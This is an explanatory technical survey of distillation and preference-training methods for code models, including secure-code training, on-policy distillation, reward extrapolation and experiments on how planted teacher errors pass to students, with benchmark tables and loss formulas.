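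Adding DPO after demonstrations reduced correctness, lowering the HumanEval score by eight points, or about 13 problems. The pairs rewarded style, and GPT-3.5 was a poor judge of correctness. When Weyssow and colleagues had it rate the final student's HumanEval+ answers, it gave similar ratings to passing and failing programs, while GPT-4 rated the passing programs clearly higher. A developer who wants better style without this loss could require every chosen answer to pass tests before the judge compares them.

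### Security

Automatic analysers can find many known security weaknesses, so developers can use them to check preferences about security, which they can't do for style. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (Saqib, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o as the teacher. Each prompt combined one of 534 weaknesses with one of 75 software libraries. GPT-4o wrote a program with the weakness, a repaired version and an explanation of both. Two analysers, CodeQL and Bandit, then examined the repaired version, and GPT-4o revised it once based on their findings. This produced 9,987 pairs, although 12.7% of the repaired programs still had a security problem.

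The researchers trained four small models to write the explanation and then the secure program. They also tried three preference methods on the same data: DPO, SimPO and their own method, localized preference optimization (LPO). SimPO resembles DPO but has no reference model and compares the average log-probability per token. LPO changes SimPO to compare only the tokens that differ between the two programs. For the faulty version of `common` and its one-line repair, those tokens would all be in the last line.

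Let $m_t$ be 1 if token $t$ differs and 0 if both programs share it. For a secure program $y_w$ and an insecure program $y_l$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\tfrac{\beta}{|y_w|}\sum_t m_t\log\pi_S(y_{w,t})-\tfrac{\beta}{|y_l|}\sum_t m_t\log\pi_S(y_{l,t})-\gamma\Big)-\alpha\sum_t(1-m_t)\log\pi_S(y_{w,t}).$$

The first term trains the student to prefer the secure tokens by a margin $\gamma$. The second is ordinary demonstration training on the rest of the secure program, with a small weight $\alpha$. The table gives the percentage of programs on the Security Eval benchmark in which the analysers found at least one weakness, so lower is better.

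| Student | Before | Demonstrations | DPO | SimPO | LPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2-2.7B | 56.0 | 29.3 | 27.5 | 28.8 | 20.9 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 55.6 | 31.1 | 29.9 | 32.9 | 15.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 54.6 | 27.4 | 27.8 | 27.6 | 14.7 |
| StarCoder2-7B | 56.3 | 31.6 | 31.8 | 32.0 | 11.4 |

Training on demonstrations alone removed almost half of the insecure programs. DPO and SimPO produced almost no further reduction, while LPO cut the remaining share by 29% to 64%.

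Saqib and colleagues attribute this to shared tokens, which they say dilute the signal from the few tokens that matter. This can't fully explain the result for DPO, because tokens before the first difference have the same probability in both programs and cancel in the comparison. Shared tokens after that point don't cancel, because the text before them differs, so they could still outweigh the important ones. DPO and SimPO may also have needed stronger settings, since they barely changed the students on any benchmark.

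LPO made the students worse at solving some programming problems. Mistral-7B solved 37.1% of a Python version of HumanEval after demonstrations and 28.7% after LPO, close to its original 27.4%. The other three students' scores did not fall on that benchmark, but all four scored lower than after demonstrations on a second set of basic problems. Without the demonstration term in the loss, StarCoder2-7B became even more secure, with weaknesses in 8.0% of programs, but its score on the Python problems fell from 38.9% to 27.4%. Saqib and colleagues attribute such failures to needlessly complicated code, and in some cases to incoherent code in which the analysers detect no problems.

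StarCoder2-7B also surpassed its teacher, GPT-4o, on security. After LPO, it wrote insecure programs for 11.4% of the Security Eval tasks, compared with 53.2% for GPT-4o even when the prompt told GPT-4o to pay attention to security. GPT-4o could describe and repair a weakness when a prompt named it, but it often failed to avoid weaknesses without such a prompt. The list of weaknesses and the analysers' feedback therefore added information that the teacher wasn't using in ordinary answers. The margin is probably somewhat inflated because the same two analysers helped prepare the training data and marked the test. Security Eval also doesn't check whether a program works correctly, and GPT-4o solved 87.7% of the Python problems, compared with 38.9% for the student.

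### Reusing a teacher's reinforcement learning attempts

During reinforcement learning from test results, a teacher produces passing and failing attempts at the same tasks, which form preference pairs. Developers normally discard these attempts and have the trained teacher write new solutions for the student. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter, 2026) tested whether the old attempts could replace the new solutions.

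For code, their teacher was Qwen3-4B-Base after 120 steps of reinforcement learning from test results. Each step covered 32 tasks with 16 attempts at each, for 61,440 saved attempts in total. The students were first trained on 338 demonstrations from tasks that the teacher had always solved, then with DPO on 2,914 tasks that it had sometimes failed. For every task, the researchers selected the passing attempt to which the teacher had assigned the highest probability, and for DPO they also selected the most probable failing attempt. The researchers had found that students tend to assign high probability to the same attempts, so this selection keeps the data close to what a student might write.

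The comparison students learned from 16,702 new correct solutions written by the finished teacher. A third group learned from a random sample of the saved passing attempts. Each cell gives pass@1 on HumanEval+ and MBPP+.

| Student | Before | New solutions | Random saved attempts | Selected attempts, demonstrations then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17.4 / 14.0 | 22.8 / 17.5 | 8.5 / 4.2 | 21.3 / 23.3 |
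| SmolLM3-3B | 17.6 / 30.0 | 44.4 / 55.1 | 41.0 / 50.8 | 43.4 / 51.0 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 25.7 / 23.5 | 21.4 / 24.3 | 28.4 / 21.0 | 28.4 / 26.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 50.2 / 48.8 | 76.8 / 65.5 | 73.9 / 64.4 | 76.4 / 65.0 |

On average, the selected attempts did 0.89 points better than new solutions (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.91), but new solutions did better in five of the eight comparisons. The selected attempts were ahead on average mainly because of two large differences, one of which arose because training on new solutions made LFM2.5-1.2B worse at HumanEval+ than it had been before training. The two approaches seem about equally good, and reusing attempts avoided generating 17.6 million tokens.

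The preference stage contributed part of this result. On MBPP+, DPO raised SmolLM3-3B from 47.2% after the short demonstration stage to 51.0%, and LFM2.5-1.2B from 23.2% to 26.0%. Tiwari and colleagues report no coding run with DPO alone, so their results can't show whether the demonstrations were necessary for code. In maths, the demonstrations did matter for some students. Gemma-2-2B solved 3.8% of a maths benchmark before training, 4.3% after DPO alone and 17.1% after demonstrations followed by DPO. It was also the student that initially assigned the lowest probability to the chosen answers, which fits Rafailov and colleagues' advice to train on the chosen answers first when another model wrote them.

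The random attempts did 4.44 points worse than new solutions. This may be partly because there were only 3,252 of them, but their content was also worse. One passing attempt at a task about removing duplicates was 6,945 tokens long and contained a correct function followed by unrelated text about Android permissions. The tests ran only the function, but a student in demonstration training would have learned to reproduce the unrelated text as well. For the same task, selecting by the teacher's probability picked a clean solution of 114 tokens. However, endlessly repeated text is also highly probable, and this rule picked 34 attempts that ran on to the length limit, compared with 14 for random selection.

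The attempts can be reused only if the teacher's developer has kept them. Owners of closed models don't normally release their models' attempts, so the method mainly suits companies that train their own small models from a large one, and open projects that publish their training records.

### Rewards from tests

Tiwari and colleagues' results also allow a comparison between rewards and demonstrations, because one student was the same base model as the teacher. The base model solved 50.2% of HumanEval+ and 48.8% of MBPP+ before reinforcement learning, and 74.9% and 63.8% afterwards. A fresh copy of the base model, trained only to imitate the teacher's correct solutions, reached 76.8% and 65.5%. Reinforcement learning had to find the solutions first, but the copy could then learn them by imitation. The copy did slightly better than the teacher, perhaps because the tests had removed the teacher's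 incorrect solutions from the training data.

Training on preferences has done worse than training on rewards on harder problems. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), Xu, Fu and colleagues compared the two methods on programming contest problems, using CodeLlama models and rewards based on test results. Their 34-billion-parameter model trained with PPO solved 22.4% of the CodeContests problems when it could submit ten programs chosen from 1,000 attempts. AlphaCode, an earlier and larger system from DeepMind, had solved 16.4%. The same CodeLlama model performed worse after DPO than after demonstration training. Their explanation is that DPO can raise the probability of programs that appear in none of the pairs, while PPO keeps testing what the model currently writes. The models are now old, but the explanation still applies to any DPO run on a fixed set of pairs.

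Miao and colleagues argue for the opposite ranking. Rewards for code often follow a fixed rule, such as 1 for passing every test, −0.3 for failing any, −0.6 for crashing and −1 for not compiling. Under this rule, a program with one syntax error gets the same reward as one with twenty. Miao and colleagues show that a model trained with DPO gives different implicit rewards to two incorrect programs that such a rule would score the same. However, they didn't run PPO or test whether programs with higher implicit rewards are generally closer to being correct. Their preference pairs also came from pass-or-fail results, which are coarser than the rule they criticize.

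Rewards may add little once a student has learned from a strong teacher. Demonstrations raised the LiveCodeBench score of X-Coder, Wu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter student, from 17.5% to 60.3%. Reinforcement learning from test results then raised it to 62.9%. Tiwari and colleagues' teacher made its 25-point gain starting from a base model that had seen no demonstrations, and some of that gain probably reflects learning to answer in the right format. A developer with access to good solutions can therefore get most of the improvement from demonstrations, and has more reason to use reinforcement learning when no such solutions exist.

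## Experiments in which the teacher scores the student's own code

Demonstrations cover only situations that the teacher reached. After training, the student continues from its own earlier output, including its mistakes, and the demonstrations may contain nothing similar. On-policy distillation avoids this problem because the student generates the training text and the teacher only scores it.

### How mistakes compound

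Suppose an agent (a model that works through a task by calling tools) has 100 steps to fix a bug. In the teacher's runs, the agent opens the right file, edits it and runs the tests. The student opens the wrong file and breaks an import, so its next test log contains an error that never appeared in the teacher's. With no training on that situation, the student is more likely to make another mistake.

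The theory of imitation learning gives a worst case. Suppose the student makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step while it remains in situations that the teacher's runs cover, and gets every step wrong after its first mistake. The chance that it has gone wrong by step $t$ is at most $t\varepsilon$, so over a task of $T$ steps the expected number of wrong steps is at most

$$\varepsilon(1+2+\dots+T)=\frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}.$$

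This bound grows with the square of the task's length. If training instead brings the error rate down to $\varepsilon$ in the situations that the student itself reaches, the student makes $\varepsilon T$ mistakes on average. If the teacher could recover from any single mistake in at most $u$ extra steps, these mistakes add at most $u\varepsilon T$ steps on average, which grows only in proportion to the task's length.

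With an error rate of one in a thousand, the worst case for a 100-step task is 4.9 wrong steps. For a 200-step task it is 18.8, almost four times as many. In the linear case, the student makes 0.1 mistakes in 100 steps and 0.2 in 200. Even if each mistake leads to ten wrong steps, the totals are only 1 and 2.

Real students do better than the worst case, because a failing test often prompts a correction. The linear bound also assumes that the student can reach the same low error rate in the messier situations its own code creates. The theory therefore gives reason to expect on-policy training to help more on long tasks than on short functions like `common`, but it doesn't predict the size of the advantage.

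### One step of on-policy distillation

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) describes the procedure. One inspiration it cites is DAgger, an older imitation-learning algorithm in which the teacher evaluates the situations the student visits.

The student writes an answer, and the training program records the probability the student gave each token. The teacher then reads the answer in a single pass and returns the probability it would have given each token. As in the earlier example with `sorted` and `list`, each token's credit is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. This credit replaces the reward in an ordinary reinforcement learning update.

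Suppose the student has written the faulty version of `common`, which ends with `return list(set(shared))`. With invented probabilities, the last line might be scored like this:

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return` | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| `list` | 0.50 | 0.05 | −2.30 |
| `(set(` | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| `shared` | 0.95 | 0.97 | +0.02 |

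Nearly all the penalty falls on `list`, where the program went wrong. Once `list` is there, the teacher also assigns `set` a high probability, so `set` receives no penalty. A penalty based on a failed test would have been the same for every token in the program.

In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a small Qwen model treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The larger teacher model heavily penalized the tokens that began the wrong lines of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from them.

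The credit for each token depends only on the teacher's score for that token, so training can use unfinished answers, but the credit does not reflect whether the program works. If the teacher nearly always solves `common` with sets, a student that solves it correctly with a loop will get negative credit for using the loop.

### Access to the teacher's probabilities

This procedure requires the teacher's probabilities for text the student wrote, so a service that reports probabilities only for its own answers isn't enough. In practice, developers run the teacher themselves. LMSYS (2026) describes Miles, a training system that hosts the teacher on its own server. The teacher can score either the token the student chose at each position or several candidate tokens.

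Owners of closed models have a commercial reason to withhold these probabilities, which reveal much more about a model than its answers do and would make it easier to copy. In all the experiments below, the teacher is a model the researchers could run themselves.

### What it costs

Thinking Machines Lab tested on-policy distillation on maths. It started with a Qwen3-8B-Base model that had reached 60% on AIME 2024 after demonstration training on 400,000 prompts. On-policy distillation raised the score to 70% in about 150 training steps, using roughly 77,000 prompts. The lab estimated that demonstration training alone would need about 2 million prompts in total to reach the same score.

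| Further training | AIME 2024 | Teacher's computation (operations) | Student's computation (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More demonstrations | about 70% (extrapolated) | 3.4 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| On-policy distillation | 70% | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ |

On-policy distillation needs about a ninth as much computation as training on demonstrations if the demonstrations already exist, and about a thirtieth if the teacher must still write them. Scoring takes little computation because the teacher reads a whole answer in one pass but has to write its own answers token by token.

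The lab never ran the demonstration training it uses for comparison, so the estimated savings depend on a trend continuing. The calculation also assumes a 32-billion-parameter teacher, but the actual teacher was Qwen3-8B, which worked slightly better. Because Qwen3-8B is the same size as the student, the experiment shows how efficiently a base model can acquire the skills of a finished model of its own size, not what a small student gains from a larger teacher.

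The lab also cites figures from Qwen3's developers, whose model scored 55.0% on AIME 2024 after off-policy distillation. Reinforcement learning raised this to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% and took 1,800 GPU-hours.

In both cases, the student had already learned from demonstrations. Reverse KL training can only adjust the probability of tokens that the student sometimes writes, so unlike demonstrations, it can't teach a technique that never appears in the student's answers.

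### Repairing real software

*SWE-OPD* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to long coding tasks, where compounding errors should matter most. The student, Qwen3.5-9B, worked as an agent in real code repositories. It could view and edit files, run shell commands and end the run itself, and a single run could reach 128,000 tokens. The teacher, Qwen3.6-27B, scored every token the student wrote. Both models' input included test logs and file contents, but the student didn't train on them.

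The researchers used 5,000 tasks from ScaleSWE, a public collection, with one run per task. In the comparison condition, the teacher attempted the same tasks and the student trained on its runs as demonstrations. The researchers kept failed and unfinished runs in both conditions. He and colleagues also trained on about 4,000 of their own tasks. They tested two versions of the scoring, one that used only the token the student chose and one that used the student's 128 most likely tokens at each position.

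The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four attempts, on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages.

| Training of Qwen3.5-9B | Training tasks | Verified | Pro | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.9 | 35.9 | 43.0 |
| Teacher's runs as demonstrations | ScaleSWE | 54.8 | 34.5 | 40.5 |
| Own runs, 128 candidates scored | ScaleSWE | 60.5 | 39.4 | 45.8 |
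| Own runs, chosen token scored | ScaleSWE | 61.7 | 37.9 | 45.2 |
| Own runs, 128 candidates scored | Researchers' own | 61.6 | 38.4 | 44.3 |
| Own runs, chosen token scored | Researchers' own | 61.3 | 38.7 | 43.1 |

On the ScaleSWE tasks, training the student to imitate the teacher's runs lowered the three benchmark scores by 3.1, 1.4 and 2.5 points, while having the teacher score the student's own runs raised them by 2.0 to 3.8. Neither version of the scoring was consistently better than the other. The researchers chose which saved version of each student to test by its agreement with the teacher, so they didn't pick the best benchmark result after the fact. They don't report the teacher's scores on these benchmarks, so it is unclear how much of the gap to the teacher the student closed.

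These results fit the theory of compounding error, but keeping all the failed runs could also explain much of the difference, because it puts demonstrations at a disadvantage. A student trained on a failed demonstration learns to repeat the actions that led to failure. When the teacher scores a failed run by the student, it can mark where the student went wrong.

He and colleagues acknowledge that training only on the teacher's successful runs would be a stronger comparison and would probably recover part of the gap, but they didn't test it. Their experiment shows that scoring beats imitating unfiltered runs, but not that it beats imitating the filtered runs a careful developer would use.

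The version with 128 candidates needed only a small part of the teacher's vocabulary. The student's four most likely tokens covered 98.4% of the teacher's probability on average, and increasing the number of candidates to 1,024 did not consistently help.

### Scoring the runs only once

In the standard procedure, the student keeps generating new runs as it improves, so the student and teacher must both be available throughout training. He et al. also tried an offline version, in which they saved the initial student's runs, had the teacher score them once, and trained the student on this fixed set.

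When trained on the researchers' own tasks, the offline student scored 63.7% on Verified, 36.5% on Pro and 46.0% on Multilingual if the teacher scored only the chosen token. If the teacher scored 128 candidates, the results were 60.2%, 38.0% and 45.3%. All six scores are higher than the untrained student's, and overall they are about as good as those from online training. Offline training took 416 GPU-hours, including 48 for the teacher's scoring, compared with 1,024 for online training. It also needed 32 GPUs at once instead of 64.

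The saved runs probably worked because the student made only one pass through the data at a low learning rate. It would have changed little, so its old mistakes would still have resembled its current ones. Longer training could make the saved runs less useful.

He and colleagues also trained GLM-4.5-Air, a much larger student with 106 billion parameters. With GLM-5.2 as the teacher, offline training raised its three scores by 0.5, 1.7 and 3.0 points. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the gains were 2.6, 3.9 and 4.6 points, even though this teacher divides text into tokens differently from the student. To handle the mismatch, they averaged over tokens wherever the boundaries differed. A developer can therefore choose a teacher from another model family, provided its probabilities are available.

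### A falling loss and a failing student

The study's clearest failure also occurred with GLM-4.5-Air. When He and colleagues trained it online with 128 scored candidates, its output became repetitive, and the repetition worsened while the training loss fell. Training on the chosen token alone remained stable.

The researchers traced a possible cause to the shortened list of candidates. Let $p(v)$ be the student's probability for token $v$, $q(v)$ the teacher's, $K$ the set of scored tokens, and $Z$ the student's total probability for that set. At each position, the loss is

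$$\sum_{v\in K}\frac{p(v)}{Z}\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

If the student and teacher assign the same probability to every scored token, the loss is zero. If the student then halves the probability of all those tokens and moves the rest to unscored tokens, every log-ratio becomes log 0.5. The loss falls to −0.69 even though the student has moved away from the teacher. This can't happen when the whole vocabulary is scored, because there are no other tokens to move the probability to.

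He and colleagues simulated the effect with a vocabulary of 102 tokens, only two of which were scored. At first, the student assigned 20% of its probability to the other 100 tokens, and the teacher assigned them 10%. After 40 updates, the student's share had risen to 46%. The loss had fallen from −0.12 to −0.50, while the true reverse KL had risen from 0.05 to 0.43. Updates based on the average credit for chosen tokens reduced the true reverse KL to 0.01.

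Thinking Machines Lab describes reverse KL as "unhackable", because a low value always means that the teacher assigns high probability to the student's behavior. That is true of the full measure but not the shortened one. The explanation for GLM's collapse is tentative, since Qwen3.5-9B trained with the same loss without trouble. He and colleagues suspect that GLM's predictions differed from its teacher's more often than Qwen's did. Either way, a developer should check the student's answers during training as well as the loss.

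### Did students exceed their teachers?

Reward extrapolation multiplies the difference between the teacher and a reference model by a factor $\lambda$, so the optimum lies beyond the teacher when $\lambda$ is greater than 1. To test the method on code, Yang and colleagues, who proposed it, trained Qwen3-4B with rewards for passing tests, then used the result to teach a copy of the original model.

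| Model | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 74.7 | 64.7 | 17.9 | 52.4 |
| Teacher | 86.0 | 70.2 | 27.3 | 61.2 |
| Student, plain on-policy distillation | 85.2 | 69.9 | 27.3 | 60.8 |
| Student, extrapolation with λ = 1.25 | 86.9 | 70.7 | 28.6 | 62.1 |

With plain distillation, the student almost exactly matched its teacher's scores, as the theory predicts. With extrapolation, it scored higher than the teacher on all three benchmarks, but its lead on HumanEval+ was only about one and a half problems out of 164.

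The student could also have improved simply because it continued the teacher's training. Yang and colleagues tested this in maths by giving the teacher another 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The teacher's average rose from 46.0 to 46.9, while a student trained with extrapolation for 50 steps reached 48.0.

In another experiment, one student learned from a maths teacher and a code teacher, both made by training the student further with reinforcement learning. The student's average score on code was 60.6 after plain on-policy distillation and 60.8 after demonstration training on the teachers' answers. On-policy training has little to correct here, because teachers made from the student write much as it does. Output-based extrapolation reached 62.0, and a simpler method that extrapolates the models' weights, without further training of the student, reached 62.6. The output-based method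 has no clear advantage on code, although it did better than the weight-based one in maths.

Li and colleagues, who proposed extrapolating internal states, later ran a test that casts doubt on how widely the result holds. They used four student-teacher pairs in maths, with each teacher made from its student by reinforcement learning. With $\lambda$ = 1.25, the students averaged 49.9, 48.8, 7.0 and 12.2, compared with 55.3, 65.6, 13.0 and 18.0 for their teachers. In three of the pairs, the student did worse than before training.

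Those three teachers had gained only 2.8 to 6.0 points from reinforcement learning, so the direction to extrapolate may have been mostly noise. On the remaining pair, the teacher had gained 16.3 points, but the student still fell short. Training length may explain this, because in Li and colleagues' runs on that pair, the extrapolated student peaked by step 150 and then declined over the rest of the 500 steps. Their own method did slightly better than the teacher on all four pairs, but on three the lead was within the usual variation between training runs.

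No student outperformed a teacher larger than itself. Yang and colleagues used a 30-billion-parameter teacher that averaged 59.7 in maths. Their 4-billion-parameter student scored 45.3 with extrapolation, 42.6 with plain on-policy distillation and 35.1 with demonstrations. For their 1.7-billion-parameter student, the scores were 25.4, 23.1 and 13.5 respectively.

On code, extrapolation from the same large teacher produced a weaker student than plain on-policy distillation. In *Reward-Aligned Distillation* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-1.7B solved 38.1% of LiveCodeBench after training with extrapolation and 43.4% after plain on-policy distillation. The teacher solved 63.3%.

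### Combining a teacher with test rewards

A teacher's token scores give detailed feedback but don't measure whether the program works. Test results do, but in less detail, so several methods from 2026 use both. Adding the two signals together isn't reliably better than using one of them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that equal parts distillation and reinforcement learning gave Qwen3-4B a LiveCodeBench score of 52.2%, compared with 53.1% for distillation alone and 52.8% for reinforcement learning alone.

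Distilled RL uses the reward to decide whether an attempt was good and the teacher to decide which parts of it get the most credit. For each token in a successful attempt, the method divides the teacher's probability by the student's, limits extreme values, and then divides by the geometric mean of these ratios over the whole attempt to get the token's weight. For a three-token attempt with ratios of 4, 1 and 0.5, the weights would be about 3.2, 0.8 and 0.4. The last division corrects for the teacher's general tendency to assign low probability to the student's text.

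In failed attempts, every token has a weight of 1, so the teacher's scores have no effect. Without this rule, the tokens that the teacher scored highest would receive the largest penalties. When Wang and colleagues removed the rule, Qwen3-4B's average on ten maths benchmarks fell from 59.0 to 50.2.

Distilled RL raised the same student's LiveCodeBench score from 44.5% to 56.0%, higher than any of the other training methods above, even though all the training problems were in maths. Wang and colleagues report no LiveCodeBench score for the teacher, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, so it is unclear whether the student matched it on code. In maths, the student and teacher scored almost the same (58.96 and 58.98), though the teacher was only twice the student's size.

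Reward-Aligned Distillation (RAD) uses test results, which can override the teacher's preference on individual tokens. At each step, RAD temporarily updates the student and has it write solutions to a separate batch of problems. The test results show which changes to the model would earn more reward, and RAD uses them to estimate whether following the teacher on each token would help or hurt. It gives each token a weight between −1 and 1, where a negative weight pushes the student away from the teacher's preference. RAD then discards the temporary update and trains the original student with these weights.

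Chen and colleagues trained two students on competition problems and tested them on 1,055 LiveCodeBench tasks. Qwen3-1.7B learned from the 30-billion-parameter Qwen teacher, and OLMo3-7B-Instruct learned from a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. RAD generates two batches of solutions at each step, so Chen and colleagues ran it for half as many steps as the other methods.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B-Instruct |
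|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9 | 43.9 |
| Reinforcement learning from test results | 29.9 | 52.3 |
| Plain on-policy distillation | 43.4 | 44.9 |
| RLAD, another hybrid | 46.0 | 50.9 |
| RAD | 54.7 | 58.7 |
| Teacher | 63.3 | 60.2 |

RAD beat the best alternative by 8.7 points for the Qwen student and 6.4 points for the OLMo student, but neither student outperformed its teacher. The OLMo student came within 1.5 points of its teacher. It did about as well as its teacher on easy problems (89.7% versus 89.4%) but worse on hard ones (24.9% versus 28.9%).

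Of the simpler methods in the table, which one worked better depended on the student. Qwen3-1.7B, which started out weak, improved far more from the teacher's scores than from test results. OLMo3-7B-Instruct gained one point from distillation and more than eight from test rewards. One explanation is that a weak student rarely writes a passing program, so it learns little from tests, while a stronger student passes often enough to learn from them. Much of the stronger student's remaining disagreement with the teacher may also be about style. A similar pattern appeared in maths, where Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an already well-trained student, gained less than a point from distillation and about five from rewards.

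In maths experiments, Chen and colleagues found that RAD's gains depend on giving each token the right weight. Randomly shuffling the weights within each answer cut Qwen3-1.7B's average score from 32.7% to 6.4%. Replacing the negative weights with zero cut it to 25.0%, so some of the benefit came from moving the student away from its teacher. In a preliminary test on software repair, a model trained with RAD solved 50.5% of SWE-bench Verified, 3.7 percentage points more than the best alternative.

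## Experiments on how teacher errors reach the student

Demonstration training and on-policy distillation have the same optimum, a student that makes each of the teacher's errors as often as the teacher does. Real training stops well short of that optimum, so the errors a student ends up with also depend on how quickly it learns them under each method. Measuring this speed requires a teacher with a known error and a student that doesn't already make it.

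### An error planted in the teacher

In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to sometimes end a list one score early. The task gives a model eight items, such as products from a shopping search, and asks for a JSON list of eight scores. They fine-tuned each teacher on lists of which about a fifth stopped after the seventh score. After fine-tuning, the teachers made this error in 19 to 22% of their sampled answers. The students had learned the task from complete lists and made it in at most one of 808 samples.

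The researchers compared two kinds of on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answers. With reverse KL, the teacher scores the tokens the student chose. With forward KL, the teacher picks its own next token at every position in the student's answer, and the student learns to predict that token. Each run lasted 42 steps of 128 prompts. For comparison, they also trained students for 71 steps on complete answers written by the teacher.

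The table shows how many percentage points each method added to the student's error rate.

| Student and teacher | Teacher's error rate (%) | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Training on teacher's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, from 4B | 19.4 | under 0.05 | 13.4 | 19.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, from 8B | 21.8 | 0 | 19.6 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, from 9B | 22.0 | under 0.05 | 19.7 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, from 9B | 22.0 | 0 | 16.4 | 23.2 |
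| Qwen3.5-4B, from 9B | 22.0 | −0.1 | 14.8 | 22.6 |
| Olmo-3-7B, from 32B | 20.8 | 0 | 23.4 | 20.0 |

A second planted error, in which the teacher repeated one item's identifier, gave the same result. Forward KL added 19.9 and 14.3 points in two model families, and reverse KL added nothing.

Training the same Qwen3 student on the teacher's answers for 42 steps raised its error rate by 10.1 points at the same learning rate and by 18.7 points at ten times that rate. The small number of steps alone therefore does not explain why reverse KL failed.

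### Why reverse KL is slow

Under reverse KL, the size of the expected update to a token depends on how likely the student is to write it. If the student almost never closes the list early, the teacher's scores almost never reinforce an early close. Under forward KL, the teacher generates the token, so the student is trained on an early close about one time in five.

Let $p$ be the student's probability of the error at the decisive token and $q$ the teacher's. If there are only two options, the log-odds of the error initially move by these amounts per visit, for a learning rate of one:

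$$\text{reverse KL: } 2p(1-p)\left[\log\frac{q}{1-q}-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right],\qquad \text{forward KL: } 2(q-p).$$

For a teacher that makes the error 20% of the time, the formulas give these values:

| Student's probability of the error | Push under reverse KL | Push under forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | 0.008 | 0.399 |
| 1% | 0.064 | 0.380 |
| 3% | 0.122 | 0.340 |
| 10% | 0.146 | 0.200 |

At a probability of 0.07%, the gradient of forward KL is almost 50 times as large as that of reverse KL, but at 10% the two are similar. Both gradients reach zero only when $p$ equals $q$, so reverse KL is slower at the start but moves toward the same solution.

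The factor $p$ remains even if the teacher scores every possible token rather than only the one the student wrote. When Li and colleagues tried this, Qwen3-1.7B made the error in 2 of 4,000 samples.

They then tested the explanation directly. At the one position where the list could end early, they enlarged the reverse-KL update to the size of the forward-KL update, without changing its direction or the updates at any other position. Qwen3-1.7B then made the error in 818 of 4,000 samples, about as often as its teacher, and the Llama student made it in 584 of 2,424, compared with none before the change. For Qwen3, tripling the update at that position was enough to produce the error in 7.2% of samples.

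The opposite change, shrinking the forward-KL update at that position to the size of the reverse-KL update, stopped the transfer on Llama but only halved it on Qwen3, where updates at other positions also shifted the decision. The formula also predicts speed poorly. It predicts that reverse KL should have added 1.7 points on Qwen3 within 42 steps, and it can't explain why the error suddenly appeared in some longer runs.

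### Errors in database queries

Two further tests used SQL, the standard language for querying databases. In the first, the teacher added a sentence after the query in 14.4% of samples, although the prompt asked for the query alone. Forward KL raised the student's rate of writing something after the query from 0.1% to 25.2%, while reverse KL left it at zero. However, none of the forward-KL students wrote the teacher's sentence. They had learned not to stop after the query, and most went on to write a second one.

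The other error is closer to an ordinary bug. In 12.9% of samples, the teacher wrote `LIMIT 2` where the correct query had `LIMIT 1`, so a query for the single largest order would still run but return two orders. Only about one training question in eight involved this choice, so training with forward KL took 84 steps to bring the student's error rate to 12.8%. With reverse KL, the student made no such errors in 1,700 samples, even after 210 steps.

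Each of these errors depends on a single token. When the researchers instead planted a ten-token false identifier, a student trained with forward KL departed from the real identifiers in 12.3% of samples but never reproduced the teacher's string. A bug that takes several unusual lines to write may therefore reach the student in an altered form.

### When reverse KL passes errors on

Reverse KL can delay an error without preventing it. Over 210 steps, three of eight Qwen3 runs learned the early-closing error, making it at a rate of 17 to 20%, close to the teacher's, while the other five stayed at or below one error in 800 samples. On the same task, two of eight Olmo runs and one of 24 Llama runs learned it.

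The delay also disappears if the student already makes the error occasionally. Reverse KL raised the error rate by 11.7 points in 42 steps when a Qwen3 student started at 0.11%, but by only one point when the student started at 0.05%. For Qwen3.5-4B, the threshold lay between 0.09% and 0.33%. A developer would need about 2,700 samples for a 95% chance of seeing an error with a rate of 0.11% even once, so an ordinary check of the student could easily miss it. Small code models probably make most common bugs far more often than that, so reverse KL offers little protection against them.

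A student can also pick up one error while being corrected for another. The researchers prepared a student that often ran past the end of the list, which its teacher did not do. Training with reverse KL fixed this, but it also made the student close the list early in 9.0% of samples, because it pushed the student toward closing the list. When the teacher never closed the list early, the student stopped running past the end and did not start closing early.

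Reward extrapolation, which trains the student to go beyond the teacher, makes such errors worse. The student initially closed early in 1.3% of samples. Plain reverse KL raised that rate by 19.8 percentage points, and extrapolation with λ = 1.4 raised it by 48.1.

Greedy decoding, the usual way of testing, can hide the errors a student learns from its teacher. The model always writes its most probable token, so an error with a probability of 20% never appears. The Qwen3 students still produced almost perfect lists under greedy decoding, but in sampled answers they made the teacher's error at the teacher's rate. Greedy scores fell somewhat for Llama and Olmo. A code model that passes its tests under greedy decoding may still fail them when users sample several answers, so developers should test it both ways.

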